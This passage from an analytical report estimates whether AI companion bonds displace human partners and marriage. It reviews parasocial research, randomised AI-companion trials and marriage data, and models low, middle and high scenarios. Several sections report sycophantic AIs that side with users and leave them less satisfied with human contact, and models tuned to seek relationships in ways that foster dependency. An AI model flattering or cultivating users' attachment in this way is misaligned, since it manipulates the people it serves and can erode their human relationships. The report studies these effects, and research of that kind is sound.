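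The largest test of when people turn to media figures is *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025). It combined four diary studies of 2,794 people in the United States and Britain during the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each day, participants recorded how hurt or rejected they felt, how long they spent with friends, family or a partner, and how long they spent on favourite shows, books, celebrities and YouTubers. Over three quarters of participants were in committed relationships.

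People who spent more time on their favourite media figures also spent slightly more time in other people's physical company. The correlation was 0.13 across participants and 0.07 across each participant's own days. This is weak evidence against displacement, because a day off leaves more time for both friends and television, which can hide a trade-off between them, and couples often watch together.

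Murray and colleagues focused more on what people did the day after they felt hurt. Feeling hurt predicted more time with favourites the next day only if the person had also spent more time than usual with people close to them. It did not predict more time with the news, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. They also found a similar pattern in a survey of 691 students just before the pandemic. This suggests that people use media figures partly to escape from relationships they already have, which fits the surveys in which married and dating people also use romantic chatbots. But the effect is tiny. After a day of more close contact than usual, going from no hurt to the most hurt possible would add only about 0.06 points on a five-point scale of time spent with favourites.

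Compensation and addition can also each explain different people's attachments. Cohen's *Parasocial relations and romantic attraction* (1997) surveyed students about their favourite characters. Among those who were dating, attachment to a character was stronger in men who were anxious about their partner and in women who felt secure with theirs.

Gabriel has since stopped using the word "surrogate". She told Medical Xpress (2020) that years of research had found no sign that people who rely on these connections are lonelier, less happy or less socially skilled. *From love actually to love actually* (Paravati, Naidu and Gabriel, 2021) notes that most research on the need to belong had looked only at conventional sources, such as time with close partners. According to the University at Buffalo's *From watching reruns to relationships, there are many ways of feeling connected* (2020), unconventional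 sources meet social needs as effectively as family or romance.

Attachments to media figures could satisfy fans and still lower marriage rates. If a sitcom met a woman's social needs as well as a husband would, she would have less reason to marry, and she might be happy. Measures of loneliness and life satisfaction therefore can't show whether these attachments have displaced relationships with people. Much of the research also comes from one group of psychologists at Buffalo, so its consistent findings are weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

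### When a character leaves the air

Losing a favourite television character can hurt, and being upset by the loss of a relationship is part of the definition of a primary bond. In *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters*, Cohen (2004) asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite character went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do after a real relationship ends. Those who felt closer to the character expected more distress, and people with an anxious-ambivalent attachment style (who want closeness but worry that others will not return it) expected the most.

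People are not always good at predicting their own grief, so studies of actual endings are more useful. Eyal and Cohen, in *When good friends say goodbye*, surveyed 279 students after the last episode of *Friends*. The strength of the attachment to a favourite character was again the best predictor of distress, though loneliness also played a part. When the Australian soap *Neighbours* seemed to have ended, 1,289 fans answered a survey, and many reported grief. Sherbrooke Record's *Grieving the loss of your favorite TV show* gives their average age as 45 and reports that most watched alone. Fans who volunteer for such a survey are likely to be the most upset, so the survey cannot show how common this grief is among all viewers.

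None of these surveys measured whether anyone had lost a friend or a partner because of the attachment. A married woman can cry over the end of a soap opera without her marriage suffering. Reports of users grieving after an AI update have the same limitation. They are evidence that the bond was strong, which bears on *b*, but they provide almost no evidence about *d*.

### Japan's fictional romances

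Viewers mostly treat television characters as company rather than as lovers, so Japan is the better comparison for romance, because people there have openly courted fictional characters for decades. Dating simulation games found a large audience in the 1990s. In 2009 Konami released *LovePlus*, in which the player maintains a relationship with a girlfriend character in real time. In 2018 Akihiko Kondo held a wedding ceremony with Hatsune Miku, a computer-generated singer.

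The number of people with such attachments is much less clear. Surveys that ask about any romantic feeling for a character have the same weakness as the broad polls on AI companionship. There is no good figure for how many adults put a character before everyone else, and we can't estimate one from famous cases like Kondo's.

In the Japanese census, the share of men aged 30 to 34 who had never married rose from about 12% in 1970 to about a third in 1990, before dating games were popular. It reached about 47% in 2005, four years before *LovePlus*, and has risen much more slowly since. So fictional romance cannot have started the fall in marriage. It may have contributed later, but a selection effect is at least as plausible, in which a growing number of single adults created a market for the games.

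### What changes when the character can answer

Like Lonesome Gal, an AI companion will not reject anyone who wants its company, so whatever draws people with low self-esteem to celebrities should draw them to AI as well. The differences between AI companions and media figures matter more for the displacement of human relationships, and most of them seem likely to increase it.

The most obvious difference between an AI and a media figure is that an AI replies. A viewer who has lost her job cannot ask a sitcom character what to do, so she still needs to ring a friend, but she could ask an AI instead. On the other hand, talking to an AI might give shy people practice and make them more willing to date. I expect this to be the smaller effect, since a partner who never takes offence gives little practice in dealing with people who do.

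An AI's memory of its user should also make it more likely to displace human relationships. Everyone who watches a series has the same history with its characters, but someone who has told an AI about her divorce and her father's illness would have to explain them again to a new boyfriend. She would have more to explain to anyone else the longer she kept talking to the AI.

An AI also adapts to one person. It can share a user's sense of humour and obscure interests, which few available partners will do, and this might make real dates disappointing. Adaptation also makes the attachment harder to share with other people. Millions of people know the same television characters, so fans can talk about them at work or watch together, and an attachment to a character can lead to friendships. Nobody else knows the companion that one user has shaped over two years of private conversation. Users can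 still meet in online forums, but they have less in common to discuss.

Providers' control over AI companions could either limit or increase the displacement of human relationships. Kondo talked to Miku through a hologram device until the manufacturer ended the service in 2020. Viewers can still watch old episodes of a cancelled television show, but users may be unable to return to the earlier version of an AI after an update changes it. Some users will go back to human company after such a loss, and others will avoid relying on an AI at all, which should limit displacement. But a provider that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to make its companion harder to leave.

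A survey by Hwang and colleagues of 303 Replika and Character.AI users supports part of this reasoning. It used parasocial questionnaires designed for television audiences, alongside newer ones. Users who saw their companion as able to think, plan and act reported stronger parasocial experiences. Those with stronger experiences engaged more with their companion and told it more about themselves, and those who engaged more were more attached and more dependent. The parasocial concept is evidently still useful for media figures that respond. But the survey measured everything at once, so it can't show that one step causes the next.

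Hwang and colleagues then had 110 of these users talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot with no designed personality. By the third week, their impressions of it had begun to resemble their impressions of their own companions. People's feelings about an AI may depend less on its particular character than they think. If so, a user who loses one companion could replace it fairly quickly, which would weaken the protection that unreliable providers might otherwise offer. But the participants already used AI companions, and people who had never wanted one might have reacted differently.

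The study measured attachment and dependence, but not whether users saw less of their friends or stopped looking for a partner. It therefore doesn't settle whether AI displaces human relationships, just as the earlier research didn't settle whether television did.

### What carries over to a forecast

The research on media figures is most useful for deciding whom to include in a forecast. People with partners and friends form attachments to media figures too, so assuming that only lonely or single people will form bonds with AI would exaggerate *d*. Treating strong feelings, or grief when a system changes, as a sign that a human relationship is missing would also exaggerate it.

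Evidence from attachments to media figures cannot supply a value for *d*, the displacement rate. Decades of television viewing have produced little sign that favourite characters replace partners, so a rate close to zero is believable, and the low scenario should allow for one. But this evidence doesn't set an upper limit, because AI systems, unlike television characters, can reply to a person, remember them and adapt to them.

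Television's other social effects are also a poor basis for forecasting whether AI bonds will replace human ones. Researchers have linked soap operas to smaller families, television to weaker civic life and celebrity endorsements to votes, but each of those effects can occur without anyone preferring a character to a partner. To find out whether replacement happens, researchers have to follow the same people over time or assign AI use at random, and measure their human relationships directly.

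## How to tell whether AI bonds replace human relationships

Suppose a woman starts talking to an AI companion every evening at 27 and is still single at 30. The AI has displaced a partner only if she would have found one without it, and nobody can observe the life she would otherwise have had. Researchers can compare people who have an AI companion with people who don't, but the comparison is useful only if the two groups would have had similar outcomes without AI companions.

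### What a convincing test needs

The surest way to make two groups alike is to assign people at random. If a coin toss determines who gets an AI companion, both groups will contain about the same number of lonely people, so selection can't explain a later difference between them. The next best method is to follow the same people over time, which can show whether heavier use came before or after a fall in human contact. But another event, such as losing a job or moving to a new city, may have caused both.

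A test also has to last long enough for the outcome to happen. Most trials of AI companionship have lasted three or four weeks, but hardly anyone meets and moves in with a partner within a month.

Studies should measure human contact itself, such as hours spent with friends, dates, new partners and break-ups. Mood is a poor substitute, because a person's loneliness score could improve even as an AI displaces a partner. Measures of mood can also disagree. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 users of conversational AI into five groups, from people who treated it as a tool to people with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but the groups differed little in loneliness. We can't tell from either result whether these users saw other people less. The four-week study by Hwang and colleagues took repeated measurements but has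 the same gap, since it tracked what users thought of a chatbot and not whom they met.

Finally, the test needs many people, because researchers can give someone an AI companion but cannot make that person bond with it. Suppose that 30% of single people would find a partner within two years without an AI companion, that one in ten of those given a companion forms a primary bond with it, and that a fifth of those who bond miss out on a partner as a result. The share who find a partner would fall from 30% to 28% in the group given companions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group. One of the largest trials so far had 2,028 people in total.

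### A month with a warmer or colder AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial, which comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers made five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how much they acted to build a relationship with the user. They used a "steering vector", a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. At the warmest setting, +1, the AI joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

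Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the 2,028 British adults to these versions. The 33% figure for emotional use of AI in Britain comes from the same group. Participants talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy debates and, separately, whether the AI could draw on their earlier chats. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

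After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so.

Attachment grew over the same weeks. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness increased whichever version of the AI they used, but faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. A month with a warm version also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100,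 while a single conversation had no such effect.

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.3, which is close to the peak. If the trend has continued, current models may have reached the level of warmth at which people become most attached.

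Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether they came to like the AI more and to want it more, because averages can hide people whose enjoyment and attachment moved in opposite directions.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more over time | 45% | 23% |
| Did not want it more | 14% | 18% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed what Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. This pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people with a warm AI and 21% of people with a cold one, or one extra case for every 23 people given the warm version. Among people who had both a warm AI and conversations about personal matters, there was one extra case for every 11. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis. It also isn't displacement, because someone can miss an AI badly and still see their friends as often as before.

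The trial did measure social health, a combination of loneliness and how connected people were to others. After four weeks, people with a warm AI scored 0.04 SD higher than those with a cold one. The margin of error ran from 0.02 SD lower to 0.10 SD higher, so there was no measurable difference. Social health is a closer measure of human contact than mood is, and the result makes it unlikely that a warm manner does much social harm within a month.

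But everyone in the main trial talked to an AI, so comparing the warm and cold versions would not reveal any harm that both cause. Participants also talked for only ten minutes on a weekday, which leaves plenty of time for a partner, whereas some people spend whole evenings with an AI companion. The trial is strong evidence that an AI's design affects how attached people become, which matters for projecting *b*, the bonded share, but it provides almost no information about *d*, the displacement rate.

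### Relief from loneliness

Other experimenters have found that AI companions make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing did not help. In another, which lasted a week, loneliness fell most on the first day. De Freitas also describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, though, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

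The fairest test of an actual companion app found no lasting benefit or harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group had a stronger desire for company and support, but this difference had gone by the end of the third week.

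That temporary rise could mean that the chatbot gave people an appetite for company or that it left them unsatisfied. Either way, displacement should have caused a fall instead, since people whose social needs an AI has met should want other people less. However, only 155 participants completed the study, probably too few to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. They also used Replika because the researchers paid them to, and few people are likely to form a primary bond that way.

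Comparisons of heavier and lighter users are less encouraging. In a four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have a particular kind of conversation. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison is as vulnerable to selection bias as a survey. Participants with nobody to see that month had more time and more reason to use the chatbot.

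Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate cause from effect by surveying more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. Their results, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), depend on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict later change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonely people turn to AI and more surprising that AI might then make them lonelier. The evidence that AI use increases loneliness is weaker, since the effect appears on only one of the two measures.

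The tendency of unhappy people to turn to AI for support is enough to explain some other alarming results. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. People with few friends and a problem they need to discuss are likely to be unhappy whether or not they have a chatbot.

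Even knowing for certain whether AI companions relieve loneliness or worsen it would not settle whether they displace partners, because loneliness is one reason people date. Users who feel less lonely may stop looking for a partner, while those who feel lonelier may look harder or retreat further into the AI.

### Time with other people

Two trials from 2026 recorded human contact directly, and they seem to disagree. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Three groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI, which took their side in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. A fourth group had no AI. People whose AI took their side were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with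 the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD), but they spent just as much time with other people.

The loss of satisfaction seems to come from comparing people with the AI. Participants who used the neutral AI felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. Among those who used the flattering AI, this gap almost disappeared, and its narrowing statistically accounted for about two fifths of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect to need more effort to get a friend, relative or partner to understand them (0.18 SD) and feel more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

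This could be an early stage of displacement. Someone who finds people more tiring than an AI may eventually see less of them, but the three-week trial was too short to show whether this happens. People may also complain a little more about their friends but keep seeing them. The AI in this trial forgot each conversation afterward, which made it a poor candidate for a lasting bond. A companion with a memory might have a larger effect.

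Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group had more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and became less lonely (0.10 SD). Their daily reports also showed that they interacted with more people, and this gap widened over the two weeks. They spent more time socialising too, though the average difference could have been due to chance. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely.

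This is the best evidence so far that using AI reduces contact with people, but it has little to do with bonds. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. ChatGPT had been replacing the small exchanges that happen when people need something from each other, which are very different from a marriage. Losing them could still make it slightly harder to meet a partner.

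Zhao and colleagues also chose participants in a way that tended to exclude the people who matter most for *d*. Everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and a man who thinks of his AI as his wife would probably refuse. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own social lives, so some may have described the improvement they expected. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with a seventh of the two-week group. On the other hand, nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at least once in that time, which would make the measured effect too small.

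The two trials can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, and both AIs may have reduced time with other people equally. Zhao and colleagues compared having AI with not having it. A plausible reading of both trials is that AI replaces some human contact because it is useful, and that flattery changes how people feel about the contact that remains.

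### A year with Character.AI

Studies lasting three weeks or a month are still too short to capture most romantic relationships. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed real companion users for longer, surveying 1,182 American users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more heavily at the second survey spent less time with people in person. They also had lower well-being, and their lower in-person contact statistically explained much of the link between heavier use and well-being. The same was true of people who confided more in the chatbots or used them more for companionship.

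Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, but their data cannot establish it. They asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, with one question about the past week. Without an earlier answer, nobody can tell whether a user's contact had fallen. A shy man who has always spent an hour a day with other people looks the same in these data as a man whose daily contact fell from four hours to one after he discovered Character.AI. They asked about current use at the same time, so the data also cannot show whether use or contact changed first.

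The study also lost nearly 63% of its original participants, mostly because they were no longer active on the website where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who did not, and 52% of them were single, compared with 41% of the original group. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but they could not correct for unmeasured ones, such as whether someone dropped out because they had fallen in love and lost interest in chatbots and surveys.

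The effects are small. People whose chatbot use was 1 SD above average reported spending 0.17 SD less time with others, so differences in use account for only about 3% of the differences in contact. Each additional SD of contact was associated with about 0.15 SD higher well-being. Multiplying these two figures implies that 1 SD of extra use is associated with a loss of roughly 0.02 SD in well-being through reduced contact. Initial Character.AI use did not directly predict well-being a year later, after controlling for initial well-being and later use.

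About a quarter of the participants who returned had stopped using the chatbots, which suggests that many attachments to AI don't last long enough to replace a human partner. Fewer than 4% of those still using them described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner, so even with a perfect measure of contact, the study would mostly describe people without an AI romance.

Zhang and colleagues asked about relationship status and adjusted for it, but they do not report how many people found or lost a partner during the year. Those numbers would have been far more useful for estimating *d* than any of the well-being scores.

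### Users who turned away from dating, and users who turned back

No trial has followed people's love lives, so the most direct evidence is what users say about their own. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had a current or former AI partner. Some said the relationship had left them less interested in romance with people. One woman said constant validation had made it harder for her to comfort anyone else.

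*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) suggests how AI bonds might replace human relationships without anyone intending it. Someone who asks an AI for practical help may mention a worry in passing and find the response surprisingly comforting. That makes them more likely to turn to the AI instead of a person next time. Over several years, such choices could leave them with an AI as their closest bond and no one they might date.

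For other participants in Chen and Hiniker's study, AI relationships did not seem to replace human ones. One woman began a relationship with an AI after a break-up and deleted the app about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. Another called her AI relationship "a trial run". She arrived at college more confident and made friends she thought she would otherwise have been too awkward to approach. One man returned to his AI companions after about a year away because he was lonely, and said he would need them less if he had a partner or a busier social life. The companions seem to have filled an existing gap in his life.

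Six of the 16 relationships had ended, five of them within six months. Chen and Hiniker's interviews show that a companion can lead one person away from dating and another towards it, so an average effect near zero could conceal large effects in both directions. The interviews can't show how common each outcome is, because Chen and Hiniker spoke to few people and found most of them through online communities.

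The definition of *d* counts only people who lose a partner because of an AI, but an AI could also help someone find one. If an AI companion gives a shy man the confidence to ask a woman out and he marries her, that marriage should offset one of the losses. A randomised trial would measure losses minus gains, and the result could be negative.

### Three values for *d*

No study has measured *d*. The trials rule out very little, because participants had brief contact with an AI and no trial reports whether anyone found or lost a partner. The worked example therefore assumes values of 5% in the low scenario, 20% in the middle and 50% in the high.

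What they mean depends on how many bonded people would have had a partner without AI. The table supposes that half would have.

| Scenario | *d* | Of 100 bonded people: have a human partner | Have none because of the AI | Would have been single anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Middle | 20% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| High | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The low value, 5%, fits the existing evidence best. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others, Guingrich and Graziano found no effect on relationships, and there is little sign that decades of attachment to television characters have displaced partners. Zero would fit nearly as well, but 5% allows for people like those in Chen and Hiniker's study who lost interest in human romance, and for harms that take longer than a month to appear.

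At 20%, two in five bonded people who would otherwise have had a partner go without one. No measured effect is nearly that large. The argument for taking the 20% figure seriously is that the trials tested something much weaker than a primary bond. Someone who turns to an AI first for comfort and closeness already gets from it much of what people want from a partner, and trials of ten minutes a day with an assigned chatbot provide little evidence of how such a person will behave over ten years.

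The high value, 50%, is close to the maximum possible. If half of bonded people would otherwise have had a partner, a rate of 50% means that everyone in that half has lost a partner or never found one. This seems unlikely among present users, because many survey respondents report both an AI romance and a human relationship. It would be more plausible if people formed these bonds in their teens, before they had ever dated, and if the AI met nearly all the needs that lead others to look for a partner.

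This ceiling is lower when AI bonds form mainly among lonely people, because fewer of them would otherwise have had a partner. If only a fifth of bonded people would have had one, *d* could not exceed its middle value. The ceiling rises as AI bonds spread beyond lonely people, so the worked example pairs a high *d* with a high *b*, although the two need not rise together.

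## Estimating the effect on marriage and partnership

The bonded share multiplied by the displacement rate gives the fall in the partnered share compared with a world without AI bonds. Partnership would have changed in that world too, since Americans began marrying later and less often decades before AI companions existed. A forecaster who attributes the whole decline in partnership to AI will therefore greatly overstate its effect.

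### The decline that came before AI

The Census Bureau (2025) puts the median age at first marriage at 30.8 for men and 28.4 for women, up from 23.5 and 21.1 in 1975. *Forty Years of Change in Adulthood Milestones Among 30-34 Year Olds*, from the National Center for Family & Marriage Research (NCFMR) at Bowling Green State University, reports that the share of people in that age group who had ever married fell from 75% in 1994 to 57% in 2024.

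Many unmarried people live with a partner. The share of adults with no partner rose from 38% in 2000 to 44% in 2019, then fell to 42% in 2023, according to Pew figures reported by CBS News. Young adults are much more likely to be single than older ones. In NCFMR's *Age Variation in Singlehood from Young Adulthood to Midlife, 2025*, at least 67% of people aged 18 to 29 in every racial group were single, compared with 28% of men and 29% of women in their forties. The worked example assumes that, without AI, half of adults aged 20 to 39 would have a partner, a round number between the levels for those two age groups.

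Researchers disagree about what caused the decline. *Bachelors Without Bachelor's* (Chambers, Goldman and Winkelmann, 2026) emphasises the worsening position of men without degrees. The share of these men who earn above the national median and are not married to a college-educated woman has fallen by more than half, which leaves women without degrees fewer financially stable men to marry. NBER's *Gender Disparities in College Enrollment and Marriage Patterns* shows that the marriage rate of women with no college education fell from about 75% for those born in 1930 to about 52% for those born around 1980.

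In *The Working-Class Marriage Decline*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Sheffield (2026) blames higher expectations and changing norms instead, because men's median earnings have held steady or risen over the past 30 years. But median earnings could miss part of the problem. Chambers and colleagues find that the marriage gap between women with and without degrees is smaller in places where fewer non-college men are jobless or in prison.

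In *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) surveyed 7,975 American adults aged 25 to 45 through the online platform Prolific in June and July 2026. They focused on those aged 25 to 34 who had never married and had no children. Among both men and women in this group, with or without a degree, most wanted to marry but only a minority felt any urgency about it. Fear of losing independence and conflict over gender roles did not seem to be major obstacles. Many respondents found dating exhausting, and people who had married tended to agree.

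Respondents who wanted children were much more likely to want marriage and to feel some urgency, so part of the decline in marriage probably reflects weaker interest in having children. Kearney and colleagues also showed respondents profiles of fictional people whose relationships, children, careers, finances and home ownership varied at random. The young, never-married group thought a fulfilling relationship would add much more to life satisfaction than children would. AI companions are meant to provide such a relationship, but the survey can't show whether this group would accept one from an AI.

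### How AI bonds could keep people single

Bellou (2013), in *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates*, describes a standard economic model of the search for a partner. People meet potential partners at some rate and settle down with the first who meets their minimum standard. The standard is higher for people who enjoy single life more. In a simplified form:

chance of finding a partner in a year = chance of meeting someone suitable × chance of settling down with them

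Suppose a woman has a 50% chance each year of meeting someone suitable, and a 40% chance of settling down with him if she does. Her chance of finding a partner is then 20% a year. If she spends more evenings with an AI and her chance of meeting someone falls to 40%, her chance of finding a partner falls to 16%. If she also comes to expect more of men, and her chance of settling down with one she meets falls to 33%, her chance of finding a partner is about 13%.

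Even a mediocre AI companion might lead some people to stop looking for a partner, because many are barely looking now. The Wheatley Institute (2026) surveyed 5,275 unmarried adults aged 22 to 35 and found that 86% expected to marry but only one in three was actively dating. KSL's *Younger generations aren't dating as much. Experts explain why* (2026) reports that only 17% of singles in another survey were actively looking for a relationship. Someone who finds dating exhausting and feels no hurry might stay at home with an AI instead. People who want children have a stronger reason to keep looking, since an AI can't be the other parent.

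The evidence that AI raises expectations is indirect. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering AI left people less satisfied with real-life interactions. These people might also hold a first date to a higher standard, but the trial didn't test this.

AI bonds could also strain existing couples. Many romantic chatbot users in the *Secret Soulmates* survey hid their use from their partner, which gives the partner reason to feel betrayed. The AI might also make leaving an unhappy relationship less frightening, because the person would still have someone to talk to. A break-up counts toward *d* if the person would still have a partner without the AI.

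Online dating is a partial comparison because it also gives people in couples an alternative. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) found in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* that a 1% increase in the use of dating websites between 2002 and 2013 raised divorces by 0.5% the following year and had no clear effect on marriages. Older users accounted for most of the divorces. But many of those who divorced may have found another human partner, whereas someone who leaves a spouse for an AI remains without one.

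### How AI could help couples form and last

An AI companion could give nervous people practice in conversation. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Dating Recession* reports that 49% of the unmarried adults surveyed said a lack of confidence got in the way of dating, and 48% mentioned bad past experiences. Many people could therefore benefit, but the evidence that AI helps consists mainly of individual stories, such as that of a student in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who arrived at college more confident.

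Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and attribute such differences to an "AI amplifier effect." They argue that an AI intensifies a user's existing emotional state, so the same product can help one person recover and deepen another's withdrawal. If they are right, practice with an AI will do more for people who already intend to date than for people who are trying to avoid it. All 30 participants came from one Chinese-language online community, and the study did not include people who had left their AI for a human partner.

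AI could also help couples by advising them. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel might calm down, understand the other person's position and apologise. But the assistant usually hears only one side, and if it flatters the user, it could make the quarrel worse. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the benefit would depend on whether the AI stays neutral.

Better matching is the most ambitious possibility. The Cato Institute points out that people who meet online can form lasting partnerships. *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026) links exposure to dating platforms with interracial marriage, though the relationship varies by platform. So software can probably change who marries whom, but this doesn't mean that more people marry. In the model used by Ershov and colleagues, easier searching attracts more people but makes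 each of them less likely to settle down, because they can readily keep looking.

Advice and matchmaking don't require a primary bond with an AI. A happily married man can ask an assistant how to apologise to his wife, and a single woman can let one choose her dates. If these uses create or save couples, a forecaster should add that effect to the partnered share separately instead of lowering *d*.

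### What happened when the internet spread

The closest precedent for widespread primary bonds with AI is the spread of the internet, which changed how people meet and how they spend their evenings. Findings differ on whether it raised or lowered marriage rates.

Bellou used surveys of 180,660 white Americans aged 21 to 30, from 1990–95, when almost no homes had broadband, and from 2001–06, when it was spreading quickly. Bellou tested whether marriage changed more in states where broadband grew more. Each extra broadband line per 100 people raised the share who had ever married by 0.53 percentage points. To reduce the risk that something else about the states explained this, Bellou also predicted broadband growth from how common home telephones were in each state in 1955, which gave an estimate of 1.2 points. Later broadband growth did not predict changes in marriage between 1990 and 1995,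 which suggests that marriage trends were not already different in states where broadband later spread faster.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. By the end of 2005 there were about 14 broadband lines per 100 people, so the result implies that broadband raised the ever-married share by 7 to 17 points. The share in 2006 was 41%, so the higher estimate implies that it would have been 24% without broadband. That would have been a fall from 55% in 1990, much steeper than the fall in the 16 years before 1990.

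Another of Bellou's estimates is too large to be a direct effect of dating sites. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of people using the sites is associated with a 7.8-point rise in the share ever married. Even if every new user married, and neither spouse would have married otherwise, the rise would be at most 2 points.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Disengaged*, found the opposite effect for fast mobile internet. 4G reached some parts of the United States years before others, and people born a few years apart in the same area could have very different teenage years. They compared people born between 1983 and 1996 across about 490 local labour markets, using data on 2.1 million men and 2 million women aged 25 to 34. For people born before 1989, who grew up without 4G, local coverage made no difference to trends in marriage. For those born in 1994, full local coverage in 2013,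 compared with none, lowered the share who had ever married by 4 percentage points among men and 6.6 among women. Local unemployment did not explain the difference.

The result for women is stronger because it remained when Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assigned people to their birth state, so that later moves could not distort the comparison. The effect on men shrank and could have been due to chance. VerBruggen, in *Is High Speed Internet the Reason You're Not Married?*, notes that marriage was declining well before the iPhone. Among men aged 21 to 30 without degrees, the married share fell faster before 2007 than afterwards.

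Dating apps may have contributed to the decline in marriage. Using data from 2017 to 2023, Ershov and colleagues found that a 1% rise in app use lowered marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. To isolate the apps' effect, they predicted local use from activity in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away, reasoning that an app becomes more useful when more people nearby join. This works only if nothing else that affects marriage spreads between those counties in the same way. If the estimate held for larger changes, doubling app use would cut marriages by about a quarter, which seems too large an effect.

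Time diaries suggest another explanation. Between 2003–07 and 2015–19, young single men without degrees gained 34 minutes a day of solitary screen leisure and lost 20 minutes a day with friends, according to Hudson and Moscoso Boedo. But less time with other people does not always mean fewer couples. Bellou also found that young single people spent less time socialising as broadband spread, yet marriage rates rose, perhaps because people also met through the early internet. A typical AI companion takes up time without introducing its user to anyone, so smartphones are probably a better guide to its effect than early broadband.

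### Three estimates

Multiplying the values of *b* and *d* gives the fall in the partnered share for each scenario in 2040.

| Scenario | *b* | *d* | Fall in partnered share | Partnered share, if 50% without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 5% | 0.15 points | 49.85% |
| Middle | 10% | 20% | 2 points | 48% |
| High | 30% | 50% | 15 points | 35% |

Under the low estimate, AI bonds leave 3 in every 2,000 adults aged 20 to 39 without a partner, which no national survey would detect. The middle estimate is as large as the recent fall in the share of unpartnered adults, from 44% to 42% in four years. Someone watching only the national trend could easily miss an effect of that size or attribute it to something else.

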